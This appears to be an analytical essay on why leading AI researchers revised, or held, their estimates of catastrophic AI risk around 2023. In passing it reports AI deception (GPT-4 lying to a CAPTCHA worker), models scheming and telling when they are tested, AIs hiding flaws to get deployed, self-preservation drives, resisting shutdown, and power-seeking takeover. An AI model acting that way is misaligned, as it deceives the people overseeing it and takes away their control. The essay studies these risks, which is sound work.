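By his own account, Bengio looked for ChatGPT's failures when it came out, and found them. Within a month or two he was more impressed than not, because the system had more or less mastered language, which he hadn't expected. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning. Bengio had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some ingredient for this, yet as far as he could tell, OpenAI had only used more computing power and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on a method that he hoped would close the remaining gap. If scale alone could do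 this much, and his method might supply the rest, human-level AI could be near. His estimate of when it would arrive dropped from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

That forecast is very confident for someone who had just been badly surprised. It leaves only a 10% chance for everything outside the range, including the possibility that the last obstacles take thirty years to overcome.

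Hinton's argument about digital hardware then persuaded Bengio that human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. Bengio also noticed that people could cheaply retrain a harmless chatbot for malicious purposes, or turn it into an agent that acts on the internet, as the program AutoGPT had shown. He reports that he read more about AI safety only after this, and concluded that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable. The alignment problem was therefore the last part of his change of mind, and he learned that control was harder than he had thought from reading, not from anything GPT-4 did.

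### What Bengio's 20% covers

In early May 2023, Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but that saying "we're doomed" wouldn't help. He described Hinton as the more pessimistic of the two. Bengio had signed the March letter calling for a pause, and he explained to WNYC Studios that he saw a "non-negligible risk" of disruption to democracies in the short term and of losing control of AI in the coming years.

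Later that month Bengio published an essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. It argues that brains are biological machines, so human-level AI is possible; that a computer with human learning abilities would surpass people because of its other advantages; and that such a system could be catastrophic if its goals didn't include human well-being. His later *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* works through the objections, partly because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

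He gave a number to Australia's ABC in July: around 20% that AI "turns out catastrophic". He also gave the parts. He saw a 50% chance that AI reaches human level within a decade, a more than 50% chance that AI or the people using it would then turn it against humanity on a large scale, and perhaps a 50% chance of holding off such attacks. The middle figure has to be about 80% for the product to come out at 20%:

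0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

Bengio's 20% includes people using AI as a weapon, so it is broader than the takeover estimates that Christiano and Samotsvety gave, and "catastrophic" needn't mean extinction. The estimate also depends heavily on how likely human-level AI is to arrive within ten years. Bengio gave no probability for that before 2023, but someone who expects human-level AI in "decades to centuries" might give it a 5% chance. With the other two factors unchanged, the estimate would have been 2%. A change in his timeline could therefore have multiplied his estimate by ten without any change in how dangerous he thought the technology was.

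### Bengio grows more hopeful, up to a point

In October 2025 Bengio was still warning that the race between companies could lead to extinction. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports Bengio's fear of machines with "preservation goals" of their own, possibly within ten years.

Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Bengio had become more optimistic because of the work of LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded to build safer AI. LawZero's core model would have no goals and would only make honest predictions about the world. Developers could build more capable systems on top of it or use it to check what other companies' agents are about to do. Of the changes of mind described here, this move toward optimism is the one most clearly based on evidence about alignment.

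Bengio's hope is for a proposed design, though, and current models haven't reassured him. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he says that several concerns were "only theoretical until this year", and the article lists early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell when people are testing it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), critics doubt that his proposal would be so solid in practice and think it may come too late, because the leading companies are moving so fast. In the same interview, Bengio calls it absurd that those companies are racing to have today's untrustworthy models design their successors. It's hard to tell from all this how he would revise his 20% estimate. He seems to have become more hopeful that safe AI is possible, but not that the leading companies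 are on course to build it.

### Hofstadter's beliefs collapse

Hofstadter described his change of mind to Amy Jo Kim on a podcast posted on June 29, 2023. He had grown up with computers so rigid that one typing error ruined a program, and he thought machines were hundreds of years from coming anywhere near a human mind. Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate, and began to answer hard questions and write poetry. In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, he describes how traumatic it was to feel his most basic beliefs give way.

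Hofstadter was surprised partly because, as he understood ChatGPT and similar systems, signals pass through the network in only one direction. His books present the self as a kind of loop, a system that represents itself, and he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of a network without loops. He concluded that the human mind may be less complex than he had believed. Readers of the transcript objected that these models feed each word they produce back in as input, which is a loop of sorts.

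Hofstadter says part of him thinks machines will eclipse people in five years, part of him thinks twenty, and part of him has no idea. He calls the destruction of humanity "certainly conceivable" but gives no probability. His main fear is that people will become as insignificant to machines as cockroaches are to people, though he says this might be okay if it took hundreds of years.

Hofstadter's reversal was less sudden than it sounded. The web forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023) drew attention to the podcast because he had energetically criticized GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public, but it also notes that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. In May of that year he told a room of Google engineers that he was "terrified", according to a book by his former student Melanie Mitchell. He had been shaken when music professors mistook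 a program's imitation of Chopin for the real thing, and he feared that human creativity might turn out to be a "bag of tricks". He had these fears years before the first large language models, which shortened the time he thought humanity had left.

Hofstadter still distrusted chatbots. In July 2023 he warned that treating them as reliable authorities would undermine "the very nature of truth", as quoted in The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023).

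### Sorting the reasons

| | Hinton | Bengio | Hofstadter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | From 30–50 years or more to 5–20 years | From decades or centuries to 5–20 years | From hundreds of years to perhaps 5 or 20 |
| Nature of machine intelligence | Copies pool what they learn, and know more with fewer connections | Scale alone improved reasoning; computers share knowledge faster | Thinking doesn't seem to need loops |
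| Alignment | Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones (his view since 2015) | Nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable (from reading in 2023) | None given |
| Social and personal | Age; freedom to speak after leaving Google | A young grandchild; doubts about the value of his own work | Distress at the thought of humanity's eclipse |
| Later probability | 10–20% for extinction within 30 years; above 50% as a personal impression of the existential threat | About 20% for catastrophe, including deliberate attacks | None given |

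All three men mention shorter timelines in explaining why they changed their minds. They put much less emphasis on alignment, and none says he changed his mind in 2023 because he saw a model deceive somebody or resist correction. That counts against the idea that they learned from the new models how hard alignment is.

Reasons based on the nature of machine intelligence don't fit neatly under any of the three explanations. If digital minds can far surpass human ones, that is grounds for a higher estimate of conditional risk, even if AI arrives no sooner and alignment is no harder per unit of intelligence. Hinton and Bengio both reasoned this way, and took GPT-4 as evidence about how far AI could surpass humans as well as when it would arrive.

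All three also mention 5 and 20 years, but Bengio cites Hinton's Cambridge lecture, and Hofstadter brings up an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton and Bengio have also collaborated for decades. The three changes of mind are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each scientist had reached the same view separately.

### How far to trust a conversion story

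People can misremember what they used to believe, but the earlier records that exist support these scientists' accounts fairly well. Hinton did expect AI to take decades, and Bengio did dismiss existential risk, if anything more bluntly in 2018 than his essay suggests.

The causes of these changes are harder to verify. Hinton has credited a joke from April 2022, a model from March 2023 and an "epiphany" about copies that share what they learn. All three may have contributed, but people tend to remember a gradual change as a few vivid moments. Bengio's story also varies a little. In his essay, he first looked for ChatGPT's mistakes and grew impressed over a month or two. TIME, which interviewed him later in the month the essay was published, writes that he had a "visceral" reaction when he encountered it.

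Journalists make the contrast between the scientists' earlier and later views even sharper. The article in Today in the Markets says Hinton believed for most of his career that AI posed no threat to humanity, which is hard to reconcile with what he said at the Royal Society. A BBC headline said Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never used the word.

The accounts still deserve to be taken seriously. It is unpleasant to conclude that one's life's work may be dangerous, and Bengio writes that people will brush such thoughts aside to protect their picture of themselves. He admits that he spent years "looking the other way". His later view is more credible because he had a strong incentive to avoid it. But this also means that his earlier low level of worry was partly wishful thinking, so some of the change in 2023 came from correcting that mistake rather than from anything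 GPT-4 revealed.

None of the three gave a probability of catastrophe before 2023, so the size of the change is unknown. They are also famous for their views on AI risk partly because newspapers are more likely to report on a scientist who changed their mind than on one who felt the same after seeing GPT-4. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had access to the same evidence and didn't change his mind.

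## The 2023 extinction statement and the scientists who did not change their minds

Hinton and Bengio explained at length why they changed their minds. Hundreds of other scientists only signed their names to an open letter in March 2023, a one-sentence statement in May, or both, while LeCun signed neither.

### A call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, organized the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. Their reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers a week after the letter's date, among them Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI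 company. The list has since grown to 31,810.

The arguments for worry were mostly old. Of the 12 works the letter cites to support its claim of "profound risks", 11 appeared before ChatGPT, including Carlsmith's report and Russell's *Human Compatible*.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signers of the letter calling for a six-month pause to ask why they had signed. They heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and most didn't share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer hadn't read the whole letter. The respondents signed because they thought companies were moving too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators or the public to notice. Many worried about misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots or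 job losses. These 37 people can't be assumed to represent all the signers, but their answers show that not everyone who signed feared extinction.

### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a much narrower statement on May 30. Its signers called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They proposed no policy and didn't describe how extinction might happen.

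Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Hinton and Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. No leader from Meta had signed.

Someone worried only about misinformation would have had no reason to sign this sentence, so it is better evidence of concern about extinction than the letter. But it gives no probability. A 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, so someone with that estimate can reasonably call the risk a global priority, as can someone who puts it at 50%. The median researcher in the 2022 survey, whose estimate was 5%, could have signed without changing their mind.

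People can endorse concern while thinking that others exaggerate the danger. In Field's survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

More people can also become willing to sign without anyone's estimate rising. In the statement's preamble, which AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* reprints, the organizers wrote that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. They wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously, so that the experts would also know about each other. A professor who had privately put the risk at 5% since 2016 had much less to lose by signing once Hinton had spoken out.

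Some of the best-known signers had been worried for years. Tegmark wrote about the danger in a 2017 book, and Russell did so in *Human Compatible* in 2019. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. We therefore can't learn anything about the effect of GPT-4 from their signatures. Bengio had changed his mind, and so had Hinton to some extent, though he had doubted since 2015 that people could control AI. Most other signers had no well-known earlier view to compare.

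Tegmark told The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, that his pessimism came largely from how dismissive society and many researchers had been. Seeing so many famous names on the statement made him more hopeful. If the statement changed his estimate at all, it presumably lowered it, as the public response lowered the estimates of three of the concerned participants in the forecasting study that spring.

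### LeCun expects people to build AI safely or not at all

Two weeks after the statement, LeCun called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). LeCun gave his reasons to The Hub, which interviewed him, Melanie Mitchell, Tegmark and Bengio before their debate in Toronto on June 22.

LeCun compares AI safety with jet engine safety. Nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, because nobody had built one, and he thinks nobody has yet invented the design that will reach human-level intelligence. He doesn't expect such a machine to become superintelligent the day someone turns it on. He expects developers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in isolation, switch them off if necessary and improve them step by step. If they can't make the technology safe, he thinks they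 won't build it, just as engineers in the 1950s seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets but gave them up as too dangerous.

Tegmark answers that restraint has already failed. Thinkers had long advised developers not to connect powerful systems to the internet or teach them to code or manipulate people, but companies had done all three under commercial pressure. He also expects companies and armies that let people make decisions to lose to those that let AI decide. This seriously weakens LeCun's example of the nuclear-powered car, because declining to build one put no company or army at a disadvantage.

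LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a desire for power. He argues that humans want to dominate each other because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, that orangutans don't, and that the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to lead. Bengio replies that survival and control would help an AI with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence, so it could seek them without an inherited urge to dominate. That answers the point about evolution, but it doesn't show that engineers couldn't train the tendency away. LeCun thought he knew how to build controllable AI, though he admitted that nobody had built his design and that he didn't know whether it worked.

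He conceded much more about chatbots, calling systems like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and saying they would still be unsafe if scaling them up produced human-level intelligence. He wasn't worried because he didn't think it would. He bet that language models of this kind, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word, would disappear within five years as people switched to more controllable systems.

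LeCun's confidence therefore rests partly on a technical forecast that can be checked in mid-2028. So far the forecast looks wrong, because the leading companies are still building on language models, which are far more capable than they were in 2023. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started a company to develop a different kind of AI. By his own reasoning, continued progress with language models is a reason to worry more, but he shows no sign of doing so.

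He also said that ChatGPT surprised the public more than researchers, who had seen the important advances two or three years earlier. This may be why it didn't change his mind. But his claim doesn't hold for all researchers, since Bengio was just as close to the work and hadn't expected a system to master language so soon.

### Ng suspects the companies

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who cofounded the Google Brain research team, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In June 2023 he and Hinton agreed publicly that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists have done.

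That October, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. Hinton replied that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat. That is a fair defense of Hinton, but it doesn't apply to the company heads who signed the statement. Even if Ng is right about them, their motives are not evidence about how likely extinction is.

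### Mitchell held the same view before and after ChatGPT

Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former student and now a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, provides the clearest comparison over time. In early 2021 she debated Russell on whether the quest for true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our time", according to Complexity Digest's *Be it resolved* (2021). She argued against the motion, and in June 2023 she argued against a very similar one.

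Mitchell thought people had been misled about what the new models could do. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep bots out, and lied to that worker. Mitchell looked into the story and told The Hub that a human had guided the model with prompts, suggested using a worker and typed everything in. GPT-4 couldn't access the web. According to OpenAI, the model did come up with the lie, so the story may still be evidence about deception, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could act alone.

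She described AI systems as tools with no desires that learn from text, whereas people also learn from having bodies and acting on the world. Deliberate misuse was the only dangerous scenario she found plausible, and she doubted that AI would give anyone a new way to destroy humanity, because society has many layers of institutions and technologies that absorb shocks. She didn't claim to know what AI would be like in 500 years, so her argument supports a low estimate only for this century.

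Bengio told The Hub that he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because preparing for it would take that long. He pointed to the decades in which people have done little about climate change.

Mitchell argued in the debate that a superintelligent machine would not misunderstand people's wishes. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) answered that it might understand them perfectly and not care. Another commenter objected that this makes a hostile AI possible but not likely, because developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. The original poster replied with Russell's argument about goals that leave something out. These two disagreed about how precisely developers can specify a goal, and GPT-4 offered little evidence on that.

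Mitchell also saw no evidence that AI would soon become autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life. That claim is weaker now that AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, but her argument about society's resilience is as hard to test as it was in 2023.

### Critics who wanted attention on present harms

The pause letter's first citation was to "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (no relation to Melanie Mitchell), publicly objected to the letter. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

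They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and steered discussion toward imagined "powerful digital minds", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Reuters also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

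This is mainly an argument about priorities. The word "imagined" suggests that the four critics thought the probability of losing control to AI was very low, but they gave no estimate. Someone who thought the risk was 5% could still agree with them that regulators should deal first with injuries people are already suffering.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied in the center's press release that governments and companies need to deal with both present harms and the risk of extinction. He mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, and pointed out that the public wasn't thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Governments can regulate both, so the two positions conflict only to the extent that talk of extinction takes attention or money away from present harms.

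### The Munk Debate

The June 22 debate was part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series that polls its audience before and after each event. Tegmark and Bengio defended the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Mitchell opposed it.

| Audience vote | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 67% | 33% |
| After | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates (*Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023) declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners by a three-point swing. At the start, 92% of the audience had said they might change their minds.

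The three-point swing is weak evidence that anybody changed their mind. The voting system failed at the end, so people had to vote later by email, and those who did may have differed from the audience as a whole. The number of votes isn't known. If two separate samples of 1,000 people had voted, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, so a swing of three points could easily be chance. Voters also didn't have to give a probability. Someone who put the risk at 2% could have voted either way, depending on what they thought counts as a threat.

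Tegmark pressed the speakers for numbers. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million, and Mitchell declined to give a figure. A summary by von Wendt first listed 10% to 50% as Bengio's estimate of existential risk, but Bengio explained in the comments that the range was for superhuman AI. He had gotten the range, which was not his own estimate, from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

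### Why the same models moved some people and not others

These scientists had all seen GPT-4, or could have. How much it should have changed their estimates of catastrophe depends heavily on what those estimates were before. For a scientist who started at 1 in 100 million, evidence three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would raise the estimate only to 3 in 100 million. Raising it to 1% would take evidence about a million times as likely, and no chatbot released in 2023 provided evidence that strong.

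Field found that experts' beliefs about AI tend to cluster. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool and tend to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the risks. The rest see future AI as an agent that may resist control. These general views seem to shape experts' answers to narrower questions, although the correlations can't show which belief came first.

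AI safety researchers and academics disagreed sharply about whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. On a five-point scale, where 5 means strong agreement that they can, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics averaged 2.9. The two groups were much closer on whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, averaging 3.7 and 3.4 respectively. There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship, so the smaller difference may be only noise, but the difference over turning off AI is probably too large for noise to explain.

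Incentives could also explain some of the split. LeCun worked for a company that was investing heavily in AI, but so did many signatories of the extinction statement, and Hinton kept quiet about his fears until he left Google.

Starting estimates can't be the whole explanation, because Bengio was also dismissive of existential risk in 2018. He and LeCun had different reasons for not worrying. Bengio thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and GPT-4 removed that reason. LeCun was relying on people's ability to build AI safely, or to stop if they couldn't, and a better chatbot is weak evidence against that. He could have shortened his timeline a lot without raising his estimate of the risk, and Tegmark thought LeCun had already shortened it a bit.

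The disagreement between Hofstadter and Mitchell is harder to explain, because they had worked together and both had long doubted that machines were close to human understanding. After seeing the same chatbots, Hofstadter feared that human thought was simpler than he had believed, while Mitchell still thought that the machines lacked something essential.

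## Researchers who had studied AI risk before ChatGPT

Unlike Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter, some people who had worked on AI risk for years had given numerical estimates of it, or at least stated their views bluntly, before 2023. Three of them announced a large change in their views in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

### Carlsmith's six steps to 5%

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report that Samotsvety's forecasters later worked through, considers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently take control from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith split this scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

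| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks such as science or strategy, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that won't seek power are much harder to build than versions that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
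| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total the most. Carlsmith expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build, but he was less sure that developers would be fooled into deploying a dangerous one. Testing should reveal many problems unless the AI hides them, and an AI will do that only if it cares about being deployed and can avoid getting caught. He also thought that $1 trillion of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, was far short of the end of human control.

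One objection to the method is that people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower estimate. Carlsmith knew this and tried a version with three steps, which gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6%. But he had deliberately made the two versions agree, so the second is a weak check on the first. When he tried low and high values for the six premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also thought the 5% should probably be a percentage point or two higher, because AI could take over without all six premises being true.

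In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate was now above 10%, and he explained why in an essay a year later. He had given a 65% chance that such systems would exist by 2070, so his original estimate of 5% implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did. He realized "fairly quickly" after releasing the report that he expected to be a lot more than 8% scared when facing machines that outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion.

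He didn't attribute the change to any particular AI system. He wondered whether he had seen enough worrying evidence between the two estimates to justify doubling his number, and answered that maybe he had, or maybe his first estimate had been wrong.

Expecting these systems sooner can hardly explain why Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5.1% to more than 10%. If he had gone from 65% to 100% confident that they would exist by 2070 and changed nothing else, his estimate would have risen only to 7.9% (5.1 ÷ 0.65). He almost certainly came to think the systems themselves were more dangerous.

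He had expected language models to improve fast, so by his own account ChatGPT and GPT-4 shouldn't have changed his explicit beliefs much. He still had a gut reaction to them, with thoughts like "fire alarm". He suspected this was a mistake, because someone who expects better AI should already be worried before it arrives.

Some predictable increase in worry is reasonable, though. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will mark the river as safe. If the boat passes that point without a sign, the risk rises to 10%, as the passenger could have predicted it probably would. If the passenger's estimate jumps to 50% instead, they must have learned something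 about the size of the waterfall or never quite believed the original numbers.

### Cotra moves her dates forward

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2020 she estimated how much computation the human brain does, used this to guess how much it would take to train such an AI, and estimated when someone could afford that much. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

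On August 3, 2022, Cotra (2022) updated her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, giving a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Stein-Perlman (2022) pointed out in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* that her median had moved from about 2050 to 2040.

Her estimate for 2036 had been 15% in 2020, so the odds had roughly tripled:

(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3.05

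In effect, she treated what she had seen and thought of over two years as about three times more likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

Much of that change came from further thinking. The first reason she listed was that she had set the bar too high. She used to picture an AI that could do almost any job a remote worker can do. By 2022 she believed that automating most of AI research would be enough, because those systems would then quickly build the more general ones. For example, if AI made human researchers ten times faster, ten years of remaining work would take them one year. She also found that she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

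Actual AI progress played a smaller part. Deep learning had kept improving as models grew, but Cotra's 2020 report had already assumed that it probably would. Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted, and she took this as evidence for earlier dates but wasn't sure how strong it was.

She also acknowledged social pressure. Most people around her had a gut belief in short timelines, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late. She had hardly ever heard that they were too early, even though most economists and machine-learning researchers would presumably have said so. This was all before ChatGPT, so forecasters could feel this pressure well before newspapers covered the subject.

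These are forecasts of dates, and her post didn't give a probability of catastrophe.

### Yudkowsky gives up on a plan

On April 1, 2022, a few days before Google announced PaLM, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post saying that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply by someone who disliked the slogan, summarizes Yudkowsky's argument that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. According to this summary, he thought people should therefore try to improve the log odds of survival, and that aiming for a dignified death was a good frame of mind for doing so.

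The log odds of an event with probability p are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, since both double the odds. Someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless therefore still has a reason to keep making small improvements.

Many readers couldn't tell whether the post was an April Fools' joke. In a comment that Yudkowsky approved, a colleague at MIRI explained that only the title and the final answer were jokes and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. The post's talk of a "0%" chance wasn't meant literally, so it doesn't provide a usable estimate, though Astral Codex Ten (2023) put his estimate at over 90% the following March.

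The same colleague said that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another leader of MIRI, had gone over the years from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier". In 2014, the *Financial Times* reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares became somewhat more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where people in the field seemed willing to cooperate, but later lost that hope.

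They were disappointed mostly by the state of alignment research. They felt that their own work had failed and didn't know of a promising new direction. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, Yudkowsky complained that almost everybody in the field was "bouncing off the real hard problems" and doing work that wouldn't help with superintelligent systems. So they came to think alignment was harder, as the first explanation for rising estimates requires, but because of how the research was going rather than how chatbots behaved.

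MIRI's pessimism didn't reverse after ChatGPT. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reports that the organization had grown even more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and that its top priority was now to persuade the public and change policy.

### Five answers from Paul Christiano in two months

Paul Christiano's estimates in the spring of 2023 could have given the impression that GPT-4 had greatly alarmed him. In March, Astral Codex Ten listed his estimate as 10% to 20%. In late April, he told the *Bankless* podcast that there might be a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level, and Fortune (2023) built an article around the remark.

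The numbers Christiano published that same month show that these answers are compatible. He put the chance of takeover at 22%. Of that, 15 points were for takeover by systems that humans build, which is in the middle of the March range. According to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, the other 7 points were for cases where those systems don't take over but build smarter ones that do. The podcast answer is close to his 46% for an irreversibly bad future. His 20% for most humans dying is lower than his figure for takeover because he thought AI systems might care about people at least a little.

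Even people who knew Christiano's work had mixed these up. One reader, who put the broadest outcome at 80% to 90%, had thought Christiano's figure was nearer 20% than 50% and found that they disagreed less than expected.

The broadest outcome is also the hardest to define, because some futures would be neither good nor irreversibly bad. A commenter on the breakdown asked, for example, how to classify a future in which a dictator uses AI to stay in power for a thousand years and then mellows.

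Christiano said he had published the list largely because people were misreading figures he had given on a podcast. He asked readers to treat each number on it as having half a significant figure. He said only the 15% related to his job, and he advised against deferring even to that. When asked whether the numbers depended on progress in alignment research, he replied that they depended little on any work then under way. He was unsure how hard the problem is, for instance whether AI systems will deceive the people who train them.

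His general outlook seems to have been similar earlier. In an interview before ChatGPT, he argued that there were many ways catastrophe might not happen, any one of which would be enough. There might be no real problem, a modest effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems.

### Ord finds no clear direction

Toby Ord had a chance to revise his 1 in 10 estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 4, 2024. He discussed what had changed since he finished writing *The Precipice* about five years earlier.

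| Development | Effect on AI risk | Ord's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Language models replaced game-playing agents as the leading systems | Lower | They aren't agents unless somebody turns them into agents, so the takeover story in *The Precipice* doesn't directly apply |
| Models read vast amounts of human writing | Lower | They have plenty of information about human values, though developers still have to make them care |
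| Models learn from human text | Lower, if it holds | Their abilities may level off near the best humans, or rise more slowly after that |
| Training costs soared | Higher | Once-cautious laboratories now depend on corporate partners who want products quickly |
| Microsoft and Google began to race | Higher | Companies may take more risks in deployment, resist regulation and find it harder to stop |
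| Governments and the public took notice | Lower | Regulation and international agreements became realistic |

Language models appear on both sides of this list. Ord called their overall effect "quite mixed". He considered the racing bad and the improved governance good, and concluded that there was "no clear direction for the overall risk". He didn't give a new numerical estimate.

Ord's figure of 1 in 10 could hide a fairly big change, because he said he usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale, everything from about 3% to 32% rounds to 1 in 10, so he could have doubled his estimate without changing the rounded figure. But he did say that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up. If he had thought AI was clearly more dangerous than before, he could have said that too.

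Ord also distinguishes between risk estimates that change because people made the world safer and those that change because people discovered it was safer all along. Governments setting up AI safety institutes would be an example of the first, while finding out that capable AI need not be an agent is closer to the second.

That discovery has not held up well. According to the summary of *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord was saying by November 2025 that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, had made language models seek goals and even scheme. This change weakens the first entry in his table, and perhaps the third.

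### What the safety community as a whole said

Surveys might show whether these five people were typical. In 2021, the MIRI colleague who explained Yudkowsky's post polled roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The best recent comparison is a survey that 59 leaders in the field answered in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security.

| | 2021 | February 2026 |
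|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A future drastically less valuable than it could have been | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Cause | AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended | Not specified |
| Deadline | None | 2100 |
| Median | 30% | 25% |

It's tempting to read the last row as a small decline. But every other row differs as well. A person who fears a nuclear war or an engineered plague would include it in the 2026 answer and leave it out of the 2021 one. A person who expects AI to go wrong in 2150 would do the opposite. (The 2021 poll also asked about losing that value because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the median for that was 20%.)

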